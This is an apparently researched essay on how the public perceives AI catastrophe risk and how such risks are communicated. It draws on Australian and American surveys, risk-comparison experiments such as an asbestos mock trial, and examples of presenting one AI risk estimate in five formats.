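The qualities that make up dread risk (uncontrollable, involuntary, hard to reduce, globally catastrophic) come close to describing what Hubinger and Christiano fear. But most people know AI as a chatbot or a feature of their phone, and their complaints reflect that. In an October 2025 poll of 1,413 Australians, 65% thought AI creates more problems than it solves (Roy Morgan, 2025). The most common reasons were that it erodes critical thinking and creativity, and that it makes things up.

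In experiments from 2025 described by the University of Zurich, Hoes and Gilardi found that people remained alert to present problems like these after reading apocalyptic warnings. A single rating for "AI" therefore mixes hazards that people would place in different parts of the map, much as "railways" covers both a derailment and a passenger falling from a platform.

*Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024) compares how academic AI experts and the general public judge a wide range of possible effects of AI. The experts saw lower risks and larger benefits. Risk counted about half as much as benefit in the public's overall judgements, and about a third as much in the experts'. With these weights, if both groups gave an application 30 points for benefit and 70 for risk, its overall value would be 30 − 35 = −5 for the public and about 30 − 23 = +7 for the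 experts. The two groups could therefore agree on an application's risks and benefits and still disagree about whether to allow it.

Both groups gave benefit more weight than risk, which is evidence against the idea that the public wants zero risk. But across many technologies, people who consider something useful also tend to consider it safe. A company that persuades the public of AI's benefits may therefore also lower the perceived risk without making AI any safer.

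The gap between experts and the public over AI risk resembles the one over nuclear power. But nuclear experts' ratings followed the death statistics, so a regulator who preferred their judgement could cite those statistics as the reason. AI experts have no such statistics for catastrophe.

*Implications for Governance in Public Perceptions of Societal-scale AI Risks* (2024) found that American voters and AI experts gave similar rankings of which large-scale AI risks are worst. However, voters considered deliberate misuse, such as terrorists building weapons with AI, more likely and much more damaging, relative to other risks, than the experts did. Voters also tended to see the risks as a chain, in which misuse leads to political and economic trouble and then to catastrophe, while experts treated them as more separate. If the voters are right, the separate risk estimates overlap and can't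 simply be added.

### Trust in whoever manages the risk

HSE's definition of a tolerable risk includes trust that somebody is controlling it, so AI may fail that test however unlikely harm is. In the Queensland survey behind the comparison with flying, only 23% of Australians trusted technology companies to ensure that AI is safe, according to Noetel. Asked what stops people using AI, 57% of respondents named privacy and 32% said they didn't trust the companies making it. About nine in ten said safeguards such as mandatory testing, independent audits, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers would increase their trust.

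Some researchers think most arguments about risk are really about trust. Otway and Thomas argued in 1982 that these disputes are often about whether the institutions making the decisions are legitimate and whether they distribute hazards and benefits fairly. *Myths of the Psychometric Paradigm* argues instead that trust in the people in charge has only a marginal influence compared with trust in the science.

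If public acceptance of AI risk depends mainly on trust in institutions, an independent regulator could make a given level of risk more acceptable without reducing it, as the licensing of activity centres may have done. If it depends more on trust in the science, a regulator would do little to increase acceptance until researchers could credibly estimate the risk. The Queensland answers suggest that a regulator would help, but they are people's predictions of how they would feel about safeguards that don't yet exist.

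### What 933 Australians would accept

The same survey is the most direct evidence on how much AI risk people would tolerate. Its main results were:

| Question | Answer |
|---|---|
| Should AI be at least as safe as commercial aviation? | 94% yes |
| Would you support a ten-year delay in advanced AI to cut catastrophic risk from 5% to 0.5%? | 80% yes |
| Would you accept a 1% catastrophic risk if AI solved climate change and extended lives by 20 years? | Half would not |

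A majority would also support delays of 50 years.

The 94% figure is less precise than it looks because few people know the risk of a flight. In the rankings above, laypeople placed commercial aviation in the middle of the 30 hazards. People who ask for aviation-level safety may be thinking of an industry with inspectors, crash investigators and trained pilots, rather than a risk of 1 death in 30 million flights.

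The 80% is clearer because the question includes numbers. Going from 5% to 0.5% in ten years means reducing the risk by about 21% a year. At that speed, Bostrom's timing rule would allow a launch once the risk was below 9.5%, so there would be no wait, because the risk starts at 5%. With the lower present-day death rate of 0.8% a year, the wait would be about two years, until the risk reached 3%. Four in five Australians would wait ten years. But Noetel's description of the choice includes only what the delay would achieve, not the medical treatments or income that people might lose because of it.

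Supporting a delay to reduce risk does not mean accepting the risk that remains. A 0.5% chance of dying is 150,000 times the risk of dying on a flight. A 0.5% risk of a catastrophe that killed everyone would have to be spread over at least 50 years to meet Britain's limit on risk to the public.

The third question does mention benefits. Someone with 40 years left to live who accepted the offer would have a 99% chance of living 60 more years, or 59.4 on average. Half of the respondents refused. They may not have believed the promise, or may have cared about something besides their own expected years, such as humanity's survival or others facing the risk without choosing it. Jones's and Bostrom's models of people who care only about their own lives don't describe these respondents.

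Häggström expected most people to refuse a 1% risk for a much longer life. He may have been too confident, because people split evenly over an offer of 20 extra years and a stable climate, and a larger benefit would presumably persuade some of those who refused.

If 94% want aviation-level safety and only half refuse a 1% risk of catastrophe, at least 44% of respondents want aviation-level safety but did not refuse the 1% risk. Fischhoff and colleagues' finding that people accept more risk when they see a large benefit may explain this, since the aviation question offered no benefit. Anyone who quotes the 94% as the public's risk limit should therefore add that it applies to AI with unspecified benefits.

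### The same question with one answer fewer

Other Australian surveys show how much results depend on the answers offered. The charity Minderoo's *Data Privacy Data Centres and Copyright* reports that in January 2026, 53% of Australians surveyed preferred a balanced approach to government regulation of AI and 36% preferred strict rules that limit risk even if they slow innovation. Without the balanced option, 69% chose strict rules.

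| Minderoo's question | August 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Strict rules, with a balanced option available | 28% | 36% |
| Strict rules, without a balanced option | 64% | 69% |

Removing one answer option raised support for strict rules by 33 points, four times the change in the three-way question over five months of news. Several of the Queensland results come from two-way choices like this. Noetel reports that 74% worried more about too little regulation than too much when forced to choose, and that 72% would put managing risks ahead of driving innovation. A middle option would probably have attracted many of them. Even with three options, though, strict rules were well ahead of minimal ones.

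Answers to questions about probability are just as sensitive to how they are asked. Rethink Priorities (2024) describes an earlier survey of Americans in which the median estimate of the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 15%, although the most common answer was about 1%. In 2023, YouGov instead let people pick up to three likely causes of extinction from a list, and 17% chose AI, compared with 55% for nuclear war and 38% for climate change. In Australia, 25% of respondents told Roy Morgan in 2025 that AI presents a risk of human extinction within two decades, up from 20% in 2023.

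These figures can't serve as limits. A 15% chance by 2100 is about 1 in 460 a year, more than 20 times Britain's limit for the public. People who gave that answer did not accept the risk by going on with their lives, any more than Starr's car passengers had consented to theirs. They may have had no way to refuse it, or they may have used the number loosely to express worry.

Surveys outside Australia have more often asked how likely or worrying an AI catastrophe is than how much risk people would accept for a given benefit. Australians may also be unusually cautious. ACS's *Aussies more scared than excited about AI* (2025), on a global study of trust in AI, reports that only 30% of Australians thought the benefits outweighed the risks, and that 55% said they had experienced benefits, compared with 73% worldwide. People in countries where more of the population has benefited from AI might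 well accept more risk, so people in countries such as India, Nigeria or China would need to be asked the same questions before the Queensland answers could be used to set a worldwide limit.

AI companies could ask their own users what level of risk they find acceptable. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* gave OpenAI's framework 0% on this point because it found no evidence that the company had asked the public this question or justified departing from the norms of other industries.

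## How people respond to risk comparisons and small probabilities

Once a regulator has an estimate of an AI risk and a limit on it, somebody has to explain both to people who will mostly see one number in a headline. Chemical companies faced a similar task in the 1980s, when they had to tell people living near their plants about very small chances of cancer. *Risk Communication, Risk Statistics, and Risk Comparisons* (Covello, Slovic and Sandman, 1988) advised plant managers on how to compare such risks with others without angering the audience. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, an American trade body, published the manual. Sandman later wrote that the client had mainly wanted the tables of comparative risks at the back, and that the three of them wrote the rest to soften those tables.

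### Fourteen kinds of comparison

Covello and colleagues thought a comparison offends people when it seems to decide for them whether a risk is acceptable. The manual's chapter *Purposes for Providing Risk Comparisons* sorts 14 kinds of comparison into five ranks on that basis. The ranking came from experience, not experiments. The right-hand column below adds an AI comparison for each rank.

| Rank | Kinds of comparison | AI equivalent |
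|---|---|---|
| 1 (best) | The same risk at two times; a risk and an official standard; different estimates of one risk | Superforecasters' 0.4% beside AI specialists' 3% |
| 2 | Acting and not acting; alternative solutions; the same risk in other places | A 5% risk now beside 0.5% after a ten-year delay |
| 3 | Average and peak risk; one source's share of the total risk of a harm | One model's share of the chance of a man-made epidemic |
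| 4 | Risk and cost; risk and benefit; workers' risk and the public's; other risks from the same source; other causes of the same illness | A 1% risk beside 20 extra years of life |
| 5 (worst) | Unrelated risks | A year of AI risk beside a flight |

The classic mistake is to tell people at a public meeting that the plant's emissions are less dangerous than their drive there. The audience takes this to mean that anyone who drives has lost the right to object. Peanut butter, which can contain a natural carcinogen, is an equally bad comparison, because few people think of it as risky. The manual also advises managers to admit the company's stake and to direct people to inspectors, independent experts and even opponents' estimates, so that nobody has to rely on the company's word.

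By these rules, comparing AI with flying is among the worst choices. But the manual was mainly for companies that wanted to reassure people. The remark about driving offends because it belittles a worry, whereas Noetel's comparison with five Dreamliners a day treats the worry as serious.

### The ranking fails its tests

In *What Do We Know About Making Risk Comparisons?* (1990), Roth, Morgan and colleagues gave four diverse groups of people the manual's 14 example statements, in a scenario where a factory manager wanted to explain the risks of ethylene oxide, a toxic gas used at the factory, to local residents. The groups' judgements did not correlate with the manual's ranking, and comparisons of unrelated risks did fairly well.

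*What Should We Know about Making Risk Comparisons?* (Slovic, Kraus and Covello, 1990) was a reply to Roth's test. Slovic and Covello had written the manual with a third author. They and Kraus pointed out that Roth's scenario was calm, and they expected unrelated comparisons to do worse with an angry audience. They also noted that the unrelated comparison in the test came with a statement that its only purpose was to put the risk in perspective. Many real ones are used to argue that the risk is acceptable.

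Branden Johnson, a researcher at New Jersey's environment department, tested both points in *Are Some Risk Comparisons More Effective Under Conflict?* (Johnson, 2003). Over 200 New Jersey residents rated the statements in either Roth's scenario or a new one where the factory was in their own town, its safety was disputed and they didn't know the manager. Neither set of ratings matched the manual's ranking, and neither did the ratings of people who lived near industry or said the scenario made them angry. More than half of all ratings were positive.

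*Risk Comparisons, Conflict, and Risk Acceptability Claims* (Johnson, 2004) describes a further experiment with 303 residents, in which some of the statements ended with "So our factory's risks should be acceptable to you." Adding this claim did not worsen the ratings. The comparisons didn't significantly lower people's estimates of the factory's risk, but they raised estimates of its benefits. The one sign of the reaction the manual had predicted was that people who read about a conflict and also saw the claim found the risk less acceptable than people who read the calm version.

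These experiments used written questionnaires, and most participants were volunteers from groups such as parent-teacher organisations. In focus groups with 22 people, participants did object, unprompted, to comparisons of unlike risks, and were uneasy about any comparison that concerned a decision they didn't control. People at an angry public meeting may therefore react differently from people filling in a form at home. Sandman accepts that research has not confirmed all of the manual's conclusions but stands by its warning about the worst comparisons.

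### A mock trial over asbestos

Slovic, Kraus and Covello also ran a small experiment on what happens when somebody challenges a comparison. They asked 117 people to act as jurors in the trial of a company that had supplied asbestos insulation to a school. All of them read that three years at the school added 0.23 in a million to a pupil's lifetime risk of death. Some also saw a table from the company's expert, which listed risks per million people:

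- 88,000 for smoking a pack a day for 20 years
- 170 for a daily diet drink containing saccharin
- 41 for chest X-rays
- 11 for eating peanut butter every day
- 4 for living in a brick house
- 0.23 for the school

A third group saw the table and then read a critique by the other side's expert, who said that the asbestos figure was an average that could hide higher peaks, that accepting one risk doesn't make a smaller one acceptable, and that the children had no choice.

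| What jurors read | Jurors | Average risk rating (1 to 7) | Found the company guilty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The risk figure alone | 30 | 3.53 | 54% |
| The figure and the table | 27 | 2.48 | 30% |
| The figure, the table and the critique | 60 | 3.53 | 52% |

A risk of 0.23 in a million spread over 75 years is about 300 times below the level that HSE regards as broadly acceptable. More than half the jurors who saw only that figure found the company guilty, so the small number alone was not enough to reassure most of them. The table reassured some jurors, but one page of criticism undid the effect.

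Johnson repeated the trial with older jurors in *Stability and Inoculation of Risk Comparisons' Effects Under Conflict* (2002) and found the same pattern with smaller shifts. The critique had little or no effect when the company's expert had already raised and answered the likely objections. An AI developer that compares its model's risk with a familiar one should therefore expect the comparison to work only until a critic replies, unless it raises and answers the objections first.

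People's prior beliefs mattered much more than the risk comparison in *Varying Risk Comparison Elements* (Johnson, 2004), where 309 people judged the same case. Their concern about asbestos and their beliefs about carcinogens explained 33% of the variation in their judgements. Adding their age, income and other characteristics, together with every feature of the comparison, raised this only to 36%. Only one feature of the comparison still mattered. People reacted more negatively when it covered injuries and illness as well as deaths. If the same holds for AI, a figure that includes economic damage or loss of political control as well as deaths will cause more concern than one that covers only deaths.

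### Comparison with an official limit

The manual put comparisons with a standard in its top rank, and a published AI risk limit would make such comparisons possible. In *How Reassuring are Risk Comparisons to Pollution Standards and Emission Limits?*, Johnson and Chess (2003) surveyed people living within a mile of industrial sites in New Jersey. Perhaps half found it reassuring that pollution was below an official limit. People with negative views of industry or government, whom officials would most like to reassure, tended to doubt the limit itself.

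Johnson and Chess also described a chemical in drinking water, at a level either just below the legal standard or at half of it after treatment. People were very concerned, and equally so, in every case, although an engineer would regard the margin between a risk and its limit as the main point.

Johnson (2003) concluded in *Public Reactions to Risk Comparisons*, a summary of the whole series, that people care far more about what somebody is doing to reduce a risk than about its size. Statements that promised to keep looking for further reductions did especially well. That promise is close to the duty under ALARP, so the public might welcome the duty more than the numerical limit that goes with it.

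### One number in several formats

Johnson's mock jurors reacted the same way whether they saw deaths per year or the chance of death per million people. But in experiments with simpler material, format has mattered a good deal. In a study by Slovic, Monahan and MacGregor (2000), forensic psychologists and psychiatrists decided whether to discharge a patient. Of those who read that 20 out of every 100 similar patients would commit a violent act, 41% refused to discharge the patient, compared with 21% of those who read that such patients had a 20% chance of doing so. A count of patients, unlike a percentage, makes people picture violent individuals. A 10% chance of AI ending the world is harder to state as a count, because there is only one world.

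People also pay too little attention to denominators. Yamagishi (1997) found that people rated cancer as riskier when told that it kills 1,286 out of 10,000 people than when told that it kills 24.14 out of 100, although the second rate is nearly twice as high. Pighin and colleagues (2011) found that a risk of "1 in 200" seems greater than the equal risk of "5 in 1,000". Anyone who compares AI risk estimates should therefore give them all in one format. Another drawback of the "1 in X" format in the earlier tables is that a bigger X means a smaller risk.

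Some readers can't compare risks correctly in any format. Lipkus, Samsa and Rimer (2001) gave well-educated Americans a short test of numeracy, the ability to understand and use numbers. Between 16% and 20% of them got the simplest questions about risk wrong, such as which of 1%, 5% and 10% is the largest risk. Peters and colleagues (2006) offered people a prize for drawing a coloured jelly bean from whichever of two bowls they chose. One bowl had 9 coloured beans among 100, and the other had 1 among 10, which gives the better chance. A third of the less numerate people chose the bowl with 9, compared with 5% of the more numerate.

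The period over which a risk is stated also affects how people respond to it. In 1978 Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein told some drivers that a car trip carries a 1 in 3.5 million chance of death, and others that a lifetime of 40,000 trips carries a 1 in 100 chance, which is the same risk. Of the drivers given the lifetime figure, 39% said they would use seat belts more, compared with 10% of those given the figure per trip. These were intentions, which people often fail to act on. Added up over time in the same way, a yearly AI risk of 1 in 1,000 becomes about 7% over 75 years.

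Changing the units can also make a limit on equipment look different. Campos and colleagues convert the aviation limit of one failure in a billion flight hours into one failure in 114,155 years of continuous flight by a single aircraft. Most people have a better sense of a year than of a billion hours, but no aircraft spends a whole year in the air.

The Open University's *Communicating risk* recommends analogies, such as comparing one in a million to 30 seconds in a year or a centimetre in about 10 kilometres. These show that the number is small, but not whether it is small enough. The same text says that the risk of a British nuclear power station releasing radiation that kills 100 people is similar to the risk of dying while cycling 10 miles. A reader could take the two dangers to be equal, even though one event kills 100 people and the other kills one, and the comparison gives no period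 for the power station.

A risk ladder is a chart that stacks hazards from least to most dangerous and marks the reader's own position. Sandman, Weinstein and Miller found in 1994 that placing the same exposure higher on the ladder made people feel more threatened but had little effect on what they intended to do. For AI, a ladder from Russell's ceiling of 1 in 100 million a year up to Christiano's 1 in 10 would have seven tenfold steps, with the British limit for the public slightly above the middle. If the ladder ended at 1 in 1,000, the same limit would be near the top.

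Tenfold steps are easy to misread. Cutting a risk from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 removes 90% of it, while cutting it again to 1 in 100,000 removes only another 9% of the original risk, although the two steps look equal on a logarithmic scale. One of the researchers behind an Australian survey, commenting on *Australians are concerned about AI risks*, thought most people are bad at judging probabilities between 0.001% and 10%. Nearly all the disputed AI risk estimates fall in that range.

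### Stating the uncertainty

Officials often leave out the uncertainty in a figure because they fear that stating it will reduce trust. Van der Bles and colleagues (2020) tested this in five experiments, one of them on the BBC's news website, with 5,780 people in total. Readers trusted an official statistic with a numerical range only slightly less than the same statistic without one. A vague verbal caveat reduced trust more. On this evidence, a developer would lose little trust by writing "1%, and between 0.5% and 2%", and more by writing that the true figure may be higher or lower.

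These experiments concerned statistics such as unemployment, where the range comes from how officials collect the data, whereas the range for AI comes mostly from disagreement. In 1999, the psychologist Michael Smithson found that people trust two sources that contradict each other less than two sources that agree on an ambiguous answer. The gap between the sceptics and the worried group in Rosenberg and colleagues' study is a contradiction of this kind rather than a margin of error. The manual suggests giving each estimate with its source, for instance the company, the government and an environmental group. Doing this for AI would at least show readers that the experts disagree.

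The same risk figure can seem higher or lower depending on the story around it. Sandman, Miller and colleagues (1993) tested this in *Agency Communication, Community Outrage, and Perception of Risk* with fictional news reports about a public meeting. In two experiments, readers rated the risk higher when the meeting was full of distrust and controversy. An AI risk estimate will therefore probably seem higher from a company that has just fired safety researchers than from a trusted inspector.

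### Messages about AI

Some critics argue that warnings of extinction distract the public from harms that AI already causes, such as bias and misinformation. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's catastrophic risks, its present harms or its benefits, except for a control group, which read nothing.

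Headlines about catastrophe raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause one by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale. People in every group still considered present harms more likely than a catastrophe. In the second experiment, catastrophe headlines lowered the rated impact of present harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale, which would support critics who say that talk of catastrophe distracts from those harms. The larger third experiment did not reproduce the drop. Overall, there is no consistent sign of distraction, though a single reading of five headlines can't show what years of coverage do.

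To study which messages make people act, *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) tested 18 messages, three for each of six themes, on 1,063 Americans. In each of 15 questions, participants saw four messages and chose the most and least compelling. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction ranked last overall.

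The method measures preferences between messages, so a message can come last and still raise concern, as Hoes and Gilardi's headlines did. Trippenbach and colleagues, who are campaigners seeking to mobilise the public, explain the result by people's reluctance to think about death, their poor grasp of exponential growth and the lack of a personal connection. The test did not compare these explanations. Their focus groups complicate the result for jobs, because people rarely connected a threat to their employment with political action and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

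The result suggests that many people would want protection from harms that a limit on deaths doesn't cover. An F-N graph doesn't count lost jobs, and a single child's suicide would barely change it.

An hour of argument about extinction can raise people's estimates of the risk, but only modestly. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* describes a talk at Harvard in March 2026 by Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, followed by a moderated conversation and questions. Among the 89 people who answered both before and after, the average estimate of the chance of extinction or severe disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, and the median moved from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Only 35 people changed their answers, and 29 of them raised their estimates. Those who had known little about the subject changed their estimates most, while two of the ten self-described experts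 lowered theirs and none raised them. The audience had chosen to attend, there was no control group, and some people may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker.

The best-known public statement on AI risk compares risks without giving numbers. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In a poll that July, 70% of 1,001 American voters agreed with it, and in a 2024 survey about 40% of 273 Harvard undergraduates did. Rethink Priorities' *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI* reports 59% agreement among Americans. Many who disagreed argued that other threats were more imminent, so the comparison seems to have prompted them to rank AI against those threats.

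No published experiment seems to have tested how people respond to a numerical limit or an aeroplane analogy for AI, although campaigners use both. A popular version of the analogy is to ask whether someone would board a plane if half the engineers who built it thought it had a 10% chance of crashing. *No, 50% of AI researchers don't believe there is a 10% risk* objects that the survey behind it had a low response rate and an unrepresentative sample, and that 20% of respondents put the chance of an extremely good outcome at 50% or more.

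AI Impacts' *What happens if you present 500 people with an argument* describes the nearest thing to a test, a small poll in four rounds. The researchers showed Americans various arguments that AI is dangerous and found the results "very confusing". In the largest round, the arguments pushed people's estimates of the risk up slightly more often than down. But an argument from expert opinion lowered them. A commenter on the piece suggested that this was because the text put the experts' estimate at around 5%, and most people had started higher. If that is right, publishing a figure of 3% would reassure an American who had guessed 15% and alarm one who had guessed 1%.

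### One estimate written five ways

Suppose an expert panel estimates a 1% chance over the next ten years that AI causes an event that kills a million people. The figures below assume that the risk is constant and that all 8 billion people are equally exposed.

| Form | The estimate | Benchmark | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly odds | 1 in 1,000 | HSE's criterion for 50 or more deaths at one site, 1 in 5,000 | 5 times too frequent |
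| Individual risk | 1 in 8 million a year | British limit for the public, 1 in 10,000 | 800 times below |
| Expected deaths | 1,000 a year | HSE's figure for a whole site, 0.075 | 13,000 times above |
| Point on an F-N graph | A million deaths at 1 in 1,000 a year | British line, extended, 1 in 100 million | 100,000 times above |
| Multiple of aviation deaths | 1,000 a year | Noetel's 150 | About 7 times |

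Yearly odds suit regulators because most industrial limits are yearly. They show how often to expect the event, but not how many people it would kill or whether the risk is rising. The seat-belt experiment suggests that people will worry less about 1 in 1,000 a year than about 7% over a lifetime, so a campaigner trying to raise concern would choose the lifetime figure.

**Individual risk** is the figure a developer would prefer to publish. It shows whether anybody bears too much of the danger, and here the risk is below even HSE's broadly acceptable level. It doesn't show that the million deaths would happen together. It also depends on who is exposed. If all the victims lived in one country of 10 million people, each person there would have a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, right at the British limit. The asbestos trial suggests that such a small number won't reassure many people by itself,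 and that a critic could undo any reassurance by mentioning the million deaths.

An economist deciding how much to spend on prevention would want the risk stated as **expected deaths**. At Britain's £2 million per death prevented, avoiding 1,000 expected deaths a year would be worth £2 billion a year. But there is a 99% probability that nobody dies in this way in the ten years. A number of deaths is easy to picture, which should make it more alarming than a percentage. People who want to play down the risk can also use it, because it looks small beside the more than a million people killed in road accidents every year. Many laypeople will also feel that it leaves out part of what they mean by risk.

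**A point on an F-N graph** is the only form that shows the frequency and the death toll separately, and it suits engineers and regulators who already use such graphs. It hides how much the result depends on the choice of line. The estimate is 100,000 times above the British line but a trillion times above the former Dutch one. Non-specialists may also misread the logarithmic axes, which make a hundred-thousandfold excess look like a gap of five steps.

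**The multiple of aviation deaths** is the easiest to put in a headline, so it suits journalists and campaigners. Readers learn that the average toll is greater than that of an industry they know, but they don't see how tiny the chance of the event is or which year was chosen for comparison. With the 414 airline deaths of 2012, the multiple would be 2.4 instead of 7. The toll equals about three full Dreamliners a year, compared with five a day in Noetel's article.

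The 1988 manual implies that people would resent this last form, while Roth's and Johnson's results suggest that most would find it reasonably helpful. Sandman's *Is This a Good Risk Comparison?* (1993) gives communicators five questions, two of which count against this form. One is whether the data on both risks are sound, and they are for flying but not for AI. The other is whether the comparison risk is more familiar or voluntary than the one under discussion, as flying is.

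Researchers could settle much of this cheaply by showing each of the five versions to a different group of 200 people and having half of each group also read a critic's reply, as in the asbestos trial. That would take 1,000 participants, about as many as Trippenbach and colleagues recruited in two days.
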